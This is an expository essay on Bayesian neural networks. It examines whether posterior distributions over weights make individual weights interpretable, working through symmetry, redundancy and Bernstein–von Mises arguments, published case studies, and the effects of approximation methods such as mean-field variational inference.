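# Whether probability distributions over neural network weights are more interpretable than single trained values

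## What a distribution over weights is, and what it is said to reveal

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its weights, or parameters, and training means changing them until the formula's outputs come close to a set of examples. A very small network, with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output, computes

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0,\,u_1x+b_1) + v_2\max(0,\,u_2x+b_2) + c.$$

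Each of the two hidden units is a ReLU, which multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The output is a weighted sum of what the two units pass on, plus another constant. If the constants count as weights, this network has seven ($u_1, u_2, b_1, b_2, v_1, v_2$ and $c$), while modern language models have billions.

Ordinary training starts with random weights. It then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from those in the examples (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The result is a point estimate, one value per weight. A stored value of 0.73 doesn't indicate whether 0.70, or even −5, would have fitted the examples just as well.

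A Bayesian neural network replaces the single trained values of a network's weights with a probability distribution over them. The idea dates from the early 1990s. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes these networks as an extension of ordinary ones that adds estimates of uncertainty, and few people dispute that description. Some authors also claim that the distributions make the weights themselves easier to interpret, because they let a reader see which weights are reliable.

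### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Let $w$ stand for all the weights together. The modeller first chooses a prior, $p(w)$, a distribution that says which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice gives every weight its own Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability of the data $D$ if a network with weights $w$, plus some noise, had produced them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

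$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. For the small network above, it is a joint distribution over seven numbers, and it can include dependencies between them, such as "if $u_1$ is large then $v_1$ is small". The marginal of $u_1$ is the distribution of $u_1$ alone, with the other six numbers averaged out. The width of a weight is the standard deviation of its marginal, as estimated by a given method.

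McCulloch and Kuhl (2025), in *Discovering uncertainty*, show that minimising squared error amounts to maximising the likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant size. Practitioners also tend to add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, and *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) notes that this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. So a normally trained network sits at or near a peak of the posterior. The posterior also describes the shape of that peak and the position of any others.

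To make a prediction, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

The University of Toronto tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* describes the predictive distribution as an infinite ensemble of networks, in which each network counts in proportion to the posterior probability of its weights. In practice, one draws perhaps a hundred sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs. Disagreement among the outputs reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge. Noise in the outcomes themselves remains even when all the sampled networks agree.

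The obstacle is $p(D)$, an integral over every possible setting of every weight. For deep networks, as RBC Borealis' *Bayesian neural networks* points out in contrast to the linear case, nobody can even write down a closed formula for the posterior over the parameters. Everything in use is therefore an approximation, and the approximations represent uncertainty about weights in rather different ways:

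- Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts it by optimisation until it lies as close to the posterior as that family allows. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Network*, introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop. Most users add the mean-field approximation, which treats each weight as independent of all the others, so that the result is a mean and a width for each weight.
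- The Laplace approximation trains the network normally and then places a Gaussian at the point estimate. Its spread comes from the curvature of the loss there: wide where the loss is flat, narrow where it is steep.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating the motion of a particle through weight space. Given enough computation the samples follow the true posterior, but the cost rules it out for large language models.
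- Langevin sampling follows the slope of the loss as training does and adds random noise at each step, so that the weights keep wandering through the plausible region and do not settle.
- Dropout sampling takes a training trick that switches off random units and leaves it on at prediction time. Each random pattern of missing units counts as one sampled network.
- A deep ensemble is several networks that someone has trained separately from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. It offers a handful of values for each weight and no explicit distribution.

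Only mean-field variational inference directly gives the user a width for every weight. With a Laplace approximation, the user gets the widths from a covariance matrix, and with samples, the user has to calculate them.

### A case where the claim is right

Suppose the model has a single weight, $y = wx + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1 and the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

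$$p(w\mid D)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 w^2\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)^2\Big).$$

The terms in $w^2$ add up to $-\tfrac12\big(1+\sum_i x_i^2\big)w^2$, which makes the posterior a Gaussian with

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \text{mean}=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If the squared inputs sum to 99, the variance is 1/100 and the width is 0.1. The prior width was 1, so the data have narrowed it tenfold. With a posterior mean of 2, $w$ has roughly a 95% probability of lying between 1.8 and 2.2.

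This is informative in the way the claim says because the weight had a meaning before anyone fitted it (the change in $y$ for one unit of $x$), no other weight in the model can substitute for it, and the calculation is exact. Greater certainty about the weight also makes the predictions more certain, since $w$ contributes $0.01x^2$ to the predictive variance at a new input $x$, and this contribution shrinks whenever the distribution over $w$ narrows.

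Even here, the width does not show whether the model is correct or whether the weight matters. The formula for the variance does not contain $y$. It depends on which inputs were collected and on the assumption that the relation is a straight line through the origin with noise of a known size. If the true relation is a curve, the width is still 0.1, and the posterior is narrow around a slope that does not exist. If the posterior mean is 0.02, the data have determined the weight just as precisely, yet deleting it would change the output very little at ordinary inputs.

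The small ReLU network lacks the linear model's main advantage, because the contribution of $u_1$ depends on $b_1$, on $v_1$, and on which of the two units learned which part of the task. Swapping the units, with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) work with classes of parameter values that produce the same training error. So a reader who learns that the distribution over $u_1$ has a width of 0.1 still doesn't know what $u_1$ does in the network.

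### The claim as its proponents make it

Mullachery, Khera and Husain (2018) make the claim most explicitly in *Bayesian Neural Networks*. They plotted the posterior of each weight in a fitted network and found that some distributions had narrow bases and others had wide ones. They interpreted a narrow base as meaning that the weight is "decidedly certain" and less sensitive to variations in the input, and a wide base as meaning that it is highly sensitive to the data. They call such insights priceless to a practitioner and unique to Bayesian networks, in contrast to an ordinary network, where one knows only the final value of each weight.

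Mullachery and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of five units. Its task was to classify a number from a winning US Powerball ticket as the first or third of the five main numbers in sorted order. The network got 81.23% of held-out cases right, compared with 82.96% for a random forest and 84.93% for a Gaussian process classifier. The paper also lists tax and stock-market data as applications but reports no results for either. They did not test their reading of the weights by comparing the effects of removing a narrow weight and a wide one, or by refitting the network to see whether the narrow weights returned to the same values.

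The task gives some reason for doubt. If all the draws came from a pool of 69, counting the possible tickets shows that the best rule is a single cut, with 20 or below classified as first and anything higher as third. With equal numbers of firsts and thirds, this rule is right about 84% of the time. One steep hidden unit can represent the cut, so the network had more units than it needed, and the lottery data don't determine which of the five represents it. A wide distribution on some weight could just mean that the network wasn't using that weight's unit.

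This reading also confuses sensitivity to the input with uncertainty about the weight. In the linear example, sensitivity to the input is $w$ itself, while the width measures how uncertain $w$ remains given the data. A charitable interpretation is that Mullachery and colleagues meant sensitivity to which data happened to be sampled. That is closer to what a posterior width describes, but it doesn't describe how the network responds to its inputs.

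In *Estimating Uncertainty of Earthquake Rupture Using Bayesian Neural Network*, Ahamed (2019) trained a network with twelve hidden units to predict whether an earthquake rupture would break through a bump in a fault. He used 1,600 of 2,000 computer simulations for training, with eight physical quantities varying between simulations. He gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimated the posterior with variational inference. The distributions of the mean weights moved away from their priors, which Ahamed takes as a sign that the network had learned from the data. He also mapped the width of every weight's distribution, arguing that this helps us understand the behaviour of the black box.

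The weight with the widest distribution on that map joined shear stress to hidden unit 4. To find out which physical quantities matter, however, Ahamed shuffled the values of one input at a time across the test cases and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling normal stress did the most harm, lowering the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) by about 7%, and normal stress was also the largest source of uncertainty in the predictions. Shear stress had a moderate role. The two findings can both be true, since one wide weight among the 96 in the first layer may have little effect. But the paper's physical conclusions rest largely on the shuffling, which, apart from the spread of the predictions, could be done on a network without weight distributions.

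Other authors have interpreted whole layers in this way. *Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image classifier had low uncertainty in the layers next to the input and output and high uncertainty in the layers between them. In one network, the standard deviation of a weight in these middle layers was twice its mean.

More prominent support for the claim comes from *Position*, a 2024 paper in which Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues argue for Bayesian methods in large-scale AI. They write that the posterior provides "a probabilistic understanding and interpretation of the parameters", and they link interpreting the role of parameters to risk assessment and safer decisions. They may mean only that each weight has a distribution, which is true by construction and explains nothing about the network. They are more cautious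 later, granting that interpreting parameters may seem less important when the network is an overparameterised stand-in for an unknown process, and saying that reproducible and interpretable inferences from deep networks still require research.

More recent work repeats the basic interpretation, usually in a weaker form. Li's (2025) master's thesis, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, studies language models that route each piece of text to specialised sub-networks. Li explains that a wide posterior for a weight means many values are plausible given the data, and a narrow one means high certainty. This is correct for an exact marginal posterior. Li does not interpret individual weights, and his experiments measure the stability of the routing and the quality of the model's confidence.

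Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, also use the language of reliability, but their measurements fit it poorly. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules. The main body of each network had ordinary weights and turned a molecule into 64 numbers, $z_1,\dots,z_{64}$. Only the last layer, which combined those numbers into a prediction, had a distribution over its weights. The average width in that layer rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while both the prediction errors and the uncertainty of the predictions fell. The pattern appeared in 30 independent runs and on five further datasets.

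On the reading of Mullachery and colleagues, the network had become less certain of its weights by seeing more data. Ahamed's criterion does no better. The prior here had a standard deviation of 1, so the growing widths moved the fitted distribution towards the prior while the network was learning more. The explanation is probably not mysterious. Leaving aside the noise and a small constant term, the predictive variance in this model is about

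$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the width of the $i$-th output weight. In the linear example the input $x$ was fixed, so a wider weight had to mean a less certain prediction. Here the body of the network can change the $z_i$, and with more data it put more of the signal on numbers whose output weights were narrow. Choi and colleagues call those dimensions "reliable". They also say that their observation does not establish why the widths grew. I would add one caution that applies to any such result: these are widths from a mean-field fit, and the exact posterior might behave differently.

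### Four separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number to answer at least four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

A posterior width is most directly a measure of how well the data determine a weight. Interpreting it requires a marginal posterior from a method accurate enough to trust, and a comparison with the prior, because a width of 0.1 means little if the prior width was also 0.1. Refitting on fresh data is an independent check, but only if the weight plays the same role in each fit, which researchers must first establish in a network with interchangeable hidden units.

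The natural way to test how much a network depends on a weight is to delete or disturb the weight and measure the change in the outputs or the loss. Researchers who prune networks do this at scale. Some of them rank weights by signal-to-noise ratio, the absolute mean divided by the width, which at least distinguishes a weight with mean 2 from one with mean 0.02 when both have a width of 0.1. Only removing the weights can show whether the ranking finds the ones that matter.

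Interpreting a weight means explaining what it does, for instance "this weight makes the output rise when the input passes 20". The explanation must then survive a test in which someone changes the weight and checks that the predicted behaviour changes and other behaviour does not. A distribution over the weight's values doesn't provide this explanation. The alternative is to design the network so that its weights have a meaning from the start, as McCulloch and Kuhl do. Their networks predict the stress in a stretched material, and each of the 14 terms in the formula is a recognisable piece of mechanics, so the weights on those terms are material parameters. They object that the weights of earlier Bayesian networks of this type "lack physical interpretability". Their own version cuts the trainable parameters per term from six to three (when the weights are independent) and ends with a model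 of four terms. Its weights are readable because of this design, although they also have distributions, which describe how the material varies from sample to sample rather than uncertainty about one true value.

Testing how far the predictions can be trusted requires new data with known answers. When a well-calibrated network gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time, and a useful network's uncertainty should also rise on inputs unlike anything in its training set. In one informal check of this sort, Mullachery and colleagues tested their network on the number zero, which no lottery ticket contains, and it returned very high uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging about the predictions, but it is compatible with any interpretation of the weights, because the averaging integral keeps only their combined effect and because the results of Choi and colleagues show the uncertainty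 of the predictions and the widths of the weight distributions moving in opposite directions.

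## Theory: what the exact posterior says about a single weight

The widths in Ahamed's map, and the growing widths that Choi and colleagues measured, came from variational fits, which only approximate the posterior. An exact posterior would mostly make individual weights harder to interpret, even if the approximation caused whatever looks odd about those widths. With the usual priors, the exact posterior gives many weights in a network the same marginal distribution, and it can leave them nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior.

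### Swapping hidden units

In the small network from before, hidden unit $i$ adds $v_i\max(0,u_ix+b_i)$ to the output. We give every weight the same Gaussian prior, then swap the weights of hidden unit 1 ($u_1, b_1, v_1$) with those of hidden unit 2 ($u_2, b_2, v_2$).

1. The exchange only reverses the order of two terms in a sum, so $f(x)$ stays the same for every $x$.
2. The likelihood depends on the weights only through $f$, so it stays the same too.
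3. The prior multiplies together one identical Gaussian per weight, so it doesn't matter which unit holds which values.
4. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Every setting of the weights therefore has exactly the same posterior density as its swapped twin.

Averaging out all the weights except $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives

$$p(u_1=a,\;u_2=a'\mid D)=p(u_1=a',\;u_2=a\mid D),$$

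and averaging over $a'$ as well gives $p(u_1=a\mid D)=p(u_2=a\mid D)$. The two weights have the same mean, the same width and the same everything else, whatever the data were and however many there were.

The same argument works for deeper networks. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) shows algebraically that reordering the outputs of one layer cancels out when the weights of the next layer undo the reordering. A layer of $M$ units has $M!$ orderings. The five-unit lottery network of Mullachery and colleagues has 120, and for a layer of 512 units the number has 1,167 digits. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) describes the Gaussian prior with equal variances as the de facto standard. Under that prior, every peak of the posterior has up to $M!$ copies per hidden layer.

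In the first layer, only the hidden units can be swapped, because each input has a fixed meaning. All the weights leaving one input therefore have the same marginal, but weights leaving different inputs can have different marginals. Between two hidden layers, the units at both ends can be swapped, so every weight has the same marginal.

Ahamed gave every weight the same prior, so under an exact posterior his map of 96 widths would contain at most eight different values, one per physical quantity. The weight between shear stress and hidden unit 4 would tie with the other eleven weights leaving shear stress, so it could not be the single widest on the map. It stood out only because the variational fit had settled on one arrangement of the hidden units.

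### A proposition about trained networks

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, put this into a formula that also covers rescaling. They convert each network to a standard version, in which the weights of each unit have length 1 and the units stand in sorted order. Their Proposition 1 then writes the distribution of the original weights as

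$$p(\Omega=\omega\mid D)=\int\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}p\big(\tilde\Omega=T_\pi(T_\Lambda(\omega)),\,\Lambda\mid D\big)\,d\Lambda .$$

Here $\tilde\Omega$ stands for the standardised weights, $T_\Lambda$ rescales the units by the factors in $\Lambda$, $T_\pi$ reorders them, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of orderings. The factor $1/|\Pi|$ means that all the orderings have equal probability. As a corollary, corresponding weights of interchangeable units have identical marginals. Laurent and colleagues state this for all the weights within a layer, which, taken literally, is too strong for a first layer with several inputs, for the reason just given.

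Laurent and colleagues use "posterior" to mean the distribution of weights that stochastic gradient descent reaches from random starting points, which is generally not the posterior from Bayes' rule. Their proof requires that the starting weights be independent and identically distributed within each layer, and that reordering the units before training only reorders them in the trained network. They prove that gradient descent has this second property, argue that momentum and the Adam optimiser do too, and doubt that optimisers which are themselves trained have it. For the posterior from Bayes' rule, the same result follows if the prior treats the units alike.

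To illustrate the effect, they trained 10,000 tiny networks to separate two clouds of 200 points centred on $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. Each network had two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with nine weights in all. They discarded the fewer than 1% of networks that failed and plotted the two output weights of the rest against each other. The plot is symmetric about the diagonal, and its main peak appears twice. When they rescaled each unit to a fixed length and sorted the units, the duplicate peak disappeared.

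A calculation shows how much a reader loses. Suppose that in one ordering the data put the incoming weight of one unit at $3\pm0.1$ and that of the other at $-1\pm0.5$. The exact posterior includes the opposite ordering with equal probability, so $u_1$ is an even mixture of the two distributions:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{3+(-1)}{2}=1,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{0.1^2+0.5^2}{2}+\frac{2^2+2^2}{2}=0.13+4=4.13.$$

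The width is $\sqrt{4.13}\approx 2.03$, and $u_2$ has the same mean and width, so the widths no longer show that one weight was five times as certain as the other. About 97% of the variance comes from the distance between the two units' weights, and the rest from uncertainty about each weight. The mean is also a poor summary, since neither unit has a weight near 1.

A plot of the whole marginal would still help somewhat here. It has a narrow peak at 3 and a broad one at −1, so a reader can see that one unit has a well-determined weight, but not which unit. In a layer with hundreds of units, the peaks will usually overlap too much to tell apart.

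### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying $u_1$ and $b_1$ by 10 and dividing $v_1$ by 10 therefore leaves the function unchanged. For example, $(u_1,b_1,v_1)=(2,\,1,\,3)$ and $(20,\,10,\,0.3)$ fit any dataset equally well.

Weight decay, or the equivalent Gaussian prior, does distinguish them, because it penalises the sum of the squares. For a unit without the constant $b$, and with $uv=6$, the penalty $u^2+v^2$ is smallest when $u=v=\sqrt6\approx2.45$. It is tempting to conclude that weight decay disposes of the scaling symmetry. It does make the rescaled versions unequally probable, but the less probable ones are still in the posterior. Suppose the data establish that $u$ is positive and that the product $uv$ is exactly 6. With standard normal priors on both weights, the marginal of $u$ is

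$$p(u\mid uv=6)\ \propto\ \frac1u\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\big(u^2+36/u^2\big)\Big),\qquad u>0,$$

which has a mean of about 2.50 and a width of about 0.50. The function has no uncertainty left in it, and more data would not narrow $u$ any further. The width reflects only how strongly the prior discourages lopsided units.

Networks trained in the ordinary way do not reach the scaling of their units with the smallest sum of squared weights either. Laurent and colleagues proved that each network has exactly one such scaling, and computed it for trained copies of a digit classifier with 392 weights. Although the copies had been trained with weight decay, none had reached the minimum. Each therefore had infinitely many rescaled versions with identical outputs and a lower training loss.

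### Weights that share a job

Swapping and rescaling are exact symmetries, and with some effort one can undo them. Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose two weights with standard normal priors affect the output only through their sum $s=w_1+w_2$, and that the data fix $s$ exactly. Each weight is then Gaussian with mean $s/2$ and variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_1\mid s)=\operatorname{Var}(w_1)-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_1,s)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}=1-\frac12=\frac12 .$$

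The width is 0.71, down from 1 under the prior. If $w_1$ is larger than expected, $w_2$ is smaller by the same amount, so the output does not change. When the output depends on $k$ weights in this way, $\operatorname{Var}(s)=k$ under the prior, and each weight keeps a variance of $1-1/k$. With ten weights the width is 0.95, and with a hundred it is 0.995. Each of the hundred weights then looks as though the data had no effect on it, although the only quantity that affects the output is known exactly.

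A wide marginal may therefore belong to a weight that the network ignores, or to one that other weights can compensate for. In the second case, the sum could still be the most important number in the model. Mullachery and colleagues took a wide base to mean sensitivity to the data, but in this example new data drawn from the same relationship would change neither the sum nor the widths.

### Networks with more units than they need

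Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, work out what redundancy does to real network architectures. They start with a linear network that has one input, one output and $M$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x .$$

A linear network with $M$ hidden units uses $2M$ weights to represent a single slope, $\beta=\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. Flipping the signs of both weights in a unit leaves $\beta$ unchanged, so with a prior centred on zero every weight has a posterior mean of zero. If the prior variance is $\tau^2$ and the data fix $\beta$ exactly, the posterior variance of each weight is $\tau^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/M^2$. The covariance between the two weights of a unit is $\beta/M$, because the $M$ products must add up to $\beta$ and the units are interchangeable. As the network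 widens, the marginal posterior of each weight approaches its prior.

For ReLU networks they describe three effects, which they call weight reallocation, balancedness and prior conformity.

Weight reallocation is possible when a network has more hidden units than it needs. Suppose we take the smallest network that fits the data and replace one of its hidden units with $k$ copies. Copy $m$ gets the original's incoming and outgoing weights, all multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$, where the shares $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. It contributes $\sqrt{\rho_m}\times\sqrt{\rho_m}=\rho_m$ of the original output, so the copies together reproduce that output. Their squared weights also add up to the original total. The likelihood and the Gaussian prior are therefore the same for every split, so the splits form a continuous surface of networks with equal posterior density.

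Near this surface, if the units have no constants, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for proportions that sum to 1) with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With one input and two copies, $\rho_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1. An incoming weight that was exactly 3 in the smallest network becomes $3\sqrt{\rho_1}$, which has a mean of 2 and a width of 0.71. If the number of copies grows in proportion to $M$, the mean of each weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$ and the covariance between copies shrinks like $1/M^2$.

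These results hold for a fixed assignment of copies to originals and under regularity assumptions, one of which Kobialka and colleagues do not verify for particular ReLU networks. They also stress that the analysis is local and does not determine the shape of the full marginal.

Balancedness applies to networks of any depth, again without constants. Let $\|W_l\|^2$ be the sum of squared weights in layer $l$, $d_l$ the number of weights in it, and $\tau_l^2$ their prior variance. Then for neighbouring layers

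$$\frac{\mathbb E\|W_l\|^2}{\tau_l^2}-d_l=\frac{\mathbb E\|W_{l+1}\|^2}{\tau_{l+1}^2}-d_{l+1}.$$

The proof uses the fact that stretching layer $l$ by a small factor has the same effect on the outputs as stretching layer $l+1$, so both change the data loss at the same rate. Integration by parts shows that, averaged over the posterior, stretching layer $l$ changes the sum of the loss and the prior penalty at a rate of $d_l$. Subtracting the penalty's average rate from $d_l$ gives the loss's average rate for each layer, and equating the two layers' rates gives the theorem.

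Under the prior alone, both sides would be zero. Each side therefore measures how far the data have shifted a layer's total squared weight from its prior value, and this shift is the same in every layer. A layer with 256 weights divides the shift among sixteen times as many weights as a layer with 16, so its average squared weight stays much closer to its prior value.

Prior conformity is the general form of the sum example. Kobialka and colleagues approximate the posterior near a well-fitting network by a Gaussian. When the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, its inverse covariance is

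$$H=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J+\frac{1}{\tau^2}I,$$

where row $i$ of $J$ lists how strongly the output for training example $i$ responds to each weight. If moving the weights in some direction $v$ changes none of these outputs, then $Jv=0$ and $Hv=v/\tau^2$. The variance in that direction is $\tau^2$, exactly as it was under the prior. In the sum example $J$ is the single row $(1,1)$, the free direction is the one that raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$, and each weight inherits half of the variance along it.

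With $n$ training examples and one output, $J$ has $n$ rows, so the data can constrain at most $n$ directions. If the number of weights $d$ is larger than $n$, a rough lower bound on the average marginal variance is $\tau^2(1-n/d)$. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this bound is 95% of the prior variance, however clean the data. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, make the related point that identifying the parameters requires more data points than parameters.

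Kobialka and colleagues drew unusually many posterior samples for such small networks. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, they drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. On a radar dataset, they drew 8 million samples from 8,000 chains. They also drew a million samples each for a bicycle-rental dataset and for a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing. Weights in the middle layers had marginals that closely matched their Gaussian priors. Weights in the first and last layers often had marginals with several peaks or a sharp concentration, which they attribute to the constants in those layers. For comparison, they drew 8 million samples for a network with too few units on the aerofoil data, and its marginals had the separate, mirrored peaks expected from swapped units.

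They also looked for redundancy directly in networks with one hidden layer. They grouped units that responded alike to the training data and checked whether output weight could shift between units in a group without changing the predictions. As the networks grew, nearly every posterior sample came to contain such a group.

The chains start from separately trained networks and count equally in the pooled result. Because the random starting procedure is the same for all units, the pooled marginals of corresponding weights would match even if the sampler had explored poorly, so this match is weak evidence that it explored well. The match with the prior is more informative, since nothing in the starting procedure guarantees it.

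A network can learn a great deal while the marginals of its weights stay close to the prior, and Ahamed's criterion would miss that learning. In a separate comparison on a dataset of concrete strength, using three hidden layers of 16 units, sampling gave a root-mean-square error of 0.270, compared with 0.297 for an ensemble of ten trained networks and 0.350 for a mean-field fit. On the bicycle data, the ensemble did slightly better than sampling (0.253 against 0.262). On an image task with ten classes and a network of 76,106 weights, sampling reached 82.7% accuracy, the ensemble 82.2% and the mean-field fit 71.3%.

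### Why more data does not settle it

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem seems to imply otherwise. Bochkina (2022) states in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that, for a regular model and many independent observations, the posterior is approximately normal and lies close to the true parameter value, with a variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters, and it grows in proportion to the number of observations $n$. Variances therefore fall like $1/n$, so a hundred times more data makes every width ten times smaller. The one-weight linear model behaves this way. Choi and colleagues say the usual expectation that more data means a tighter posterior rests on this theorem, but point out that the theorem does not cover their own model.

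The theorem has conditions, and neural networks break at least two of them.

- The posterior must concentrate around a single parameter value, as *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) sets out. With $M$ interchangeable units that differ from each other, at least $M!$ separate points fit equally well, so none of them can attract more than a fraction $1/M!$ of the probability.
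- The Fisher information must be non-singular, a condition that appears in the version quoted by *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025). This means that every direction of change in the parameters must affect the probability of the data. In the sum example the information matrix is proportional to $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose determinant is zero, so the inverse that should supply the variances does not exist. Rescaling a ReLU unit creates a direction of the same kind.

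According to the 2019 paper, the theorem does not require the model to be correctly specified. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) uses the theorem to motivate a Gaussian approximation but acknowledges that neural networks cannot meet all of the theorem's conditions.

Without these conditions the posterior can take shapes that are nothing like a bell. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) gives the general form, which after a change of coordinates is a mixture of terms such as $\exp(-n\,\xi_1^{2k_1}\xi_2^{2k_2}\cdots)$ multiplied by powers of the coordinates. The simplest case is easy to work out. Let $y=uvx+\text{noise}$, with noise variance 1, inputs that are all 1 or −1, and data whose best-fitting slope is exactly zero. The likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-nu^2v^2/2)$, which is high wherever $u$ or $v$ is near zero and so forms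 a cross. With standard normal priors, averaging out $v$ leaves

$$p(u\mid D)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{1+nu^2}} .$$

As the number of observations grows from 100 to 10,000, the width of $u$ shrinks extremely slowly, from about 0.57 to about 0.43. The width of the slope $uv$, which is all that affects the predictions, shrinks at the normal rate, from below 0.1 to below 0.01.

The problem comes from how the model describes the function, and it also occurs outside neural networks. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) studies linear models of systems that change over time. In the standard description of such a system, different parameter values can produce the same behaviour, and the posterior over those parameters cannot satisfy a Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The posterior does satisfy one when the system is described in a canonical form that removes this ambiguity.

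### What the joint posterior keeps

A defender can fairly reply that all of this concerns marginals, whereas the posterior is a joint distribution. In the two-unit example, the joint posterior contains the pairs $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ and practically never $(3,3)$. In the sum example, it specifies the sum exactly and gives the two weights a correlation of −1. Kobialka and colleagues also found intricate correlations among the samples from the larger aerofoil network, although many of the marginals resembled the prior.

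Quantities computed from the whole function can also follow the classical theorem. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) derives a Bernstein–von Mises result for a measure of how much an input variable matters. Its experiments with a network of 50 hidden units per layer support the result when the network can represent the true function. This helps readers who want to know which inputs matter, but it gives less support to the original claim that they can learn something by looking at the weights one at a time.

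One way to try to restore meaning to single weights is to put the units of every sample into a standard order. In the example with weights near 3 and −1, sorting by size recovers $3\pm0.1$ and $-1\pm0.5$ almost perfectly because the two distributions hardly overlap. If both weights were independently $1\pm0.5$, sorting would always put the larger one first and give means of 1.28 and 0.72, a difference created by the sorting. A more careful method matches the units of one sampled network to those of another by what they do. A sampler that stays close to one trained network avoids the other orderings, but its widths describe only the posterior near that network.

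Some architectures have fewer symmetries. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over an image, and only whole channels can swap places, so the top-left weight of a grid never swaps with the centre one. Laurent and colleagues calculate that such a layer has fewer interchangeable units per weight than an ordinary layer, by a factor equal to the area of the grid, or nine for a 3-by-3 grid. Splitting the channels into groups reduces the number of orderings further. Eight channels have 40,320 orderings, but only 576 if they must stay within two groups of four. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, force different layers to use the same ordering. In all these architectures, the units that can still swap remain indistinguishable from one another.

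An asymmetric prior can separate the two marginals. If the modeller centres the prior for unit 1 on 3 and the prior for unit 2 on −1, the swapped version becomes improbable. But the labels then come from the modeller, which is reasonable if there was a reason to expect a unit of each kind, as there is when the weights are material parameters. If the modeller chose the centres only to break the tie, a difference between the marginals may reflect that choice more than the data.

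Even a perfect ordering would not remove the redundancy, since changes in $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the sum example can still offset each other. It would not make different networks identical either. Laurent and colleagues compared the predictions of 1,000 image classifiers they had trained separately on the same data, and concluded that the chance of training two similar ones was extremely low. A unit in one of those networks may have no counterpart in the next, and in that case there is no single weight for a marginal to describe.

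## Theory: how the approximation method changes the reported width

Magris and Iosifidis (2022) explain in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* that sampling requires too much computation for most networks. The widths that users see therefore usually come from an approximation and depend on the method as well as the data. Two standard methods can give widths that differ by a factor of three for the same weight in the same posterior, and the gap can be much larger when many weights serve the same function.

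### What a mean-field width measures

Variational inference picks, from a simple family, the distribution $q$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(w)\,\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\,dw .$$

This is zero when $q$ equals the posterior and large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Nobody can evaluate it directly for a neural network, because it contains $p(D)$. Minimising it is equivalent, however, to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

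$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\ln p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the KL term penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior.

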